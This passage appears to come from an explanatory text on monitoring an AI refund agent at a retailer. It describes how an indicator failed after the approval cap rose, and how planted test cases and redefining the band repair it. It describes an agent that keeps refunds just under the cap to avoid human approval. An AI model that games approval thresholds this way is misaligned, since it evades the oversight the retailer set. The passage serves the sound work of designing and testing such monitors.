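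The results from the two halves of the year, however, suggest that the indicator's performance changed. The faults alone are weak evidence of this. If three of seven faults had a warning, all three would fall among the first four by chance about one time in nine. The planted cases are much stronger evidence, since a difference as large as nine out of ten versus one out of ten would arise by chance only about one time in 1,000.

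The risk manager finds the reason in the payment system's settings. On 1 July, the retailer raised the agent's cap from $500 to $650, and nobody updated the indicator. An agent that stays just under the cap to avoid approval now offers $649, well outside the indicator's band. The only planted case that the indicator flagged after June was an old one for $495.

The retailer should therefore redefine the indicator to cover refunds up to $50 below the current cap, for items that cost more than the cap. Because it stored every tool call, it can test this definition on the second half of the year. Suppose the new version would have raised four alerts, two of them false, warned of two of the three faults in time, and flagged nine of the ten planted cases. It would then meet all three conditions.

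That result is encouraging, but the retailer chose the new definition after seeing how the old one had failed. The alert threshold of seven a week also comes from the old band, and ordinary refunds may be more or less common in the new one. The retailer can adopt the new definition provisionally, plant another 20 cases and review the definition after six months. Software should read the cap from the payment system, so the band moves whenever the cap does.
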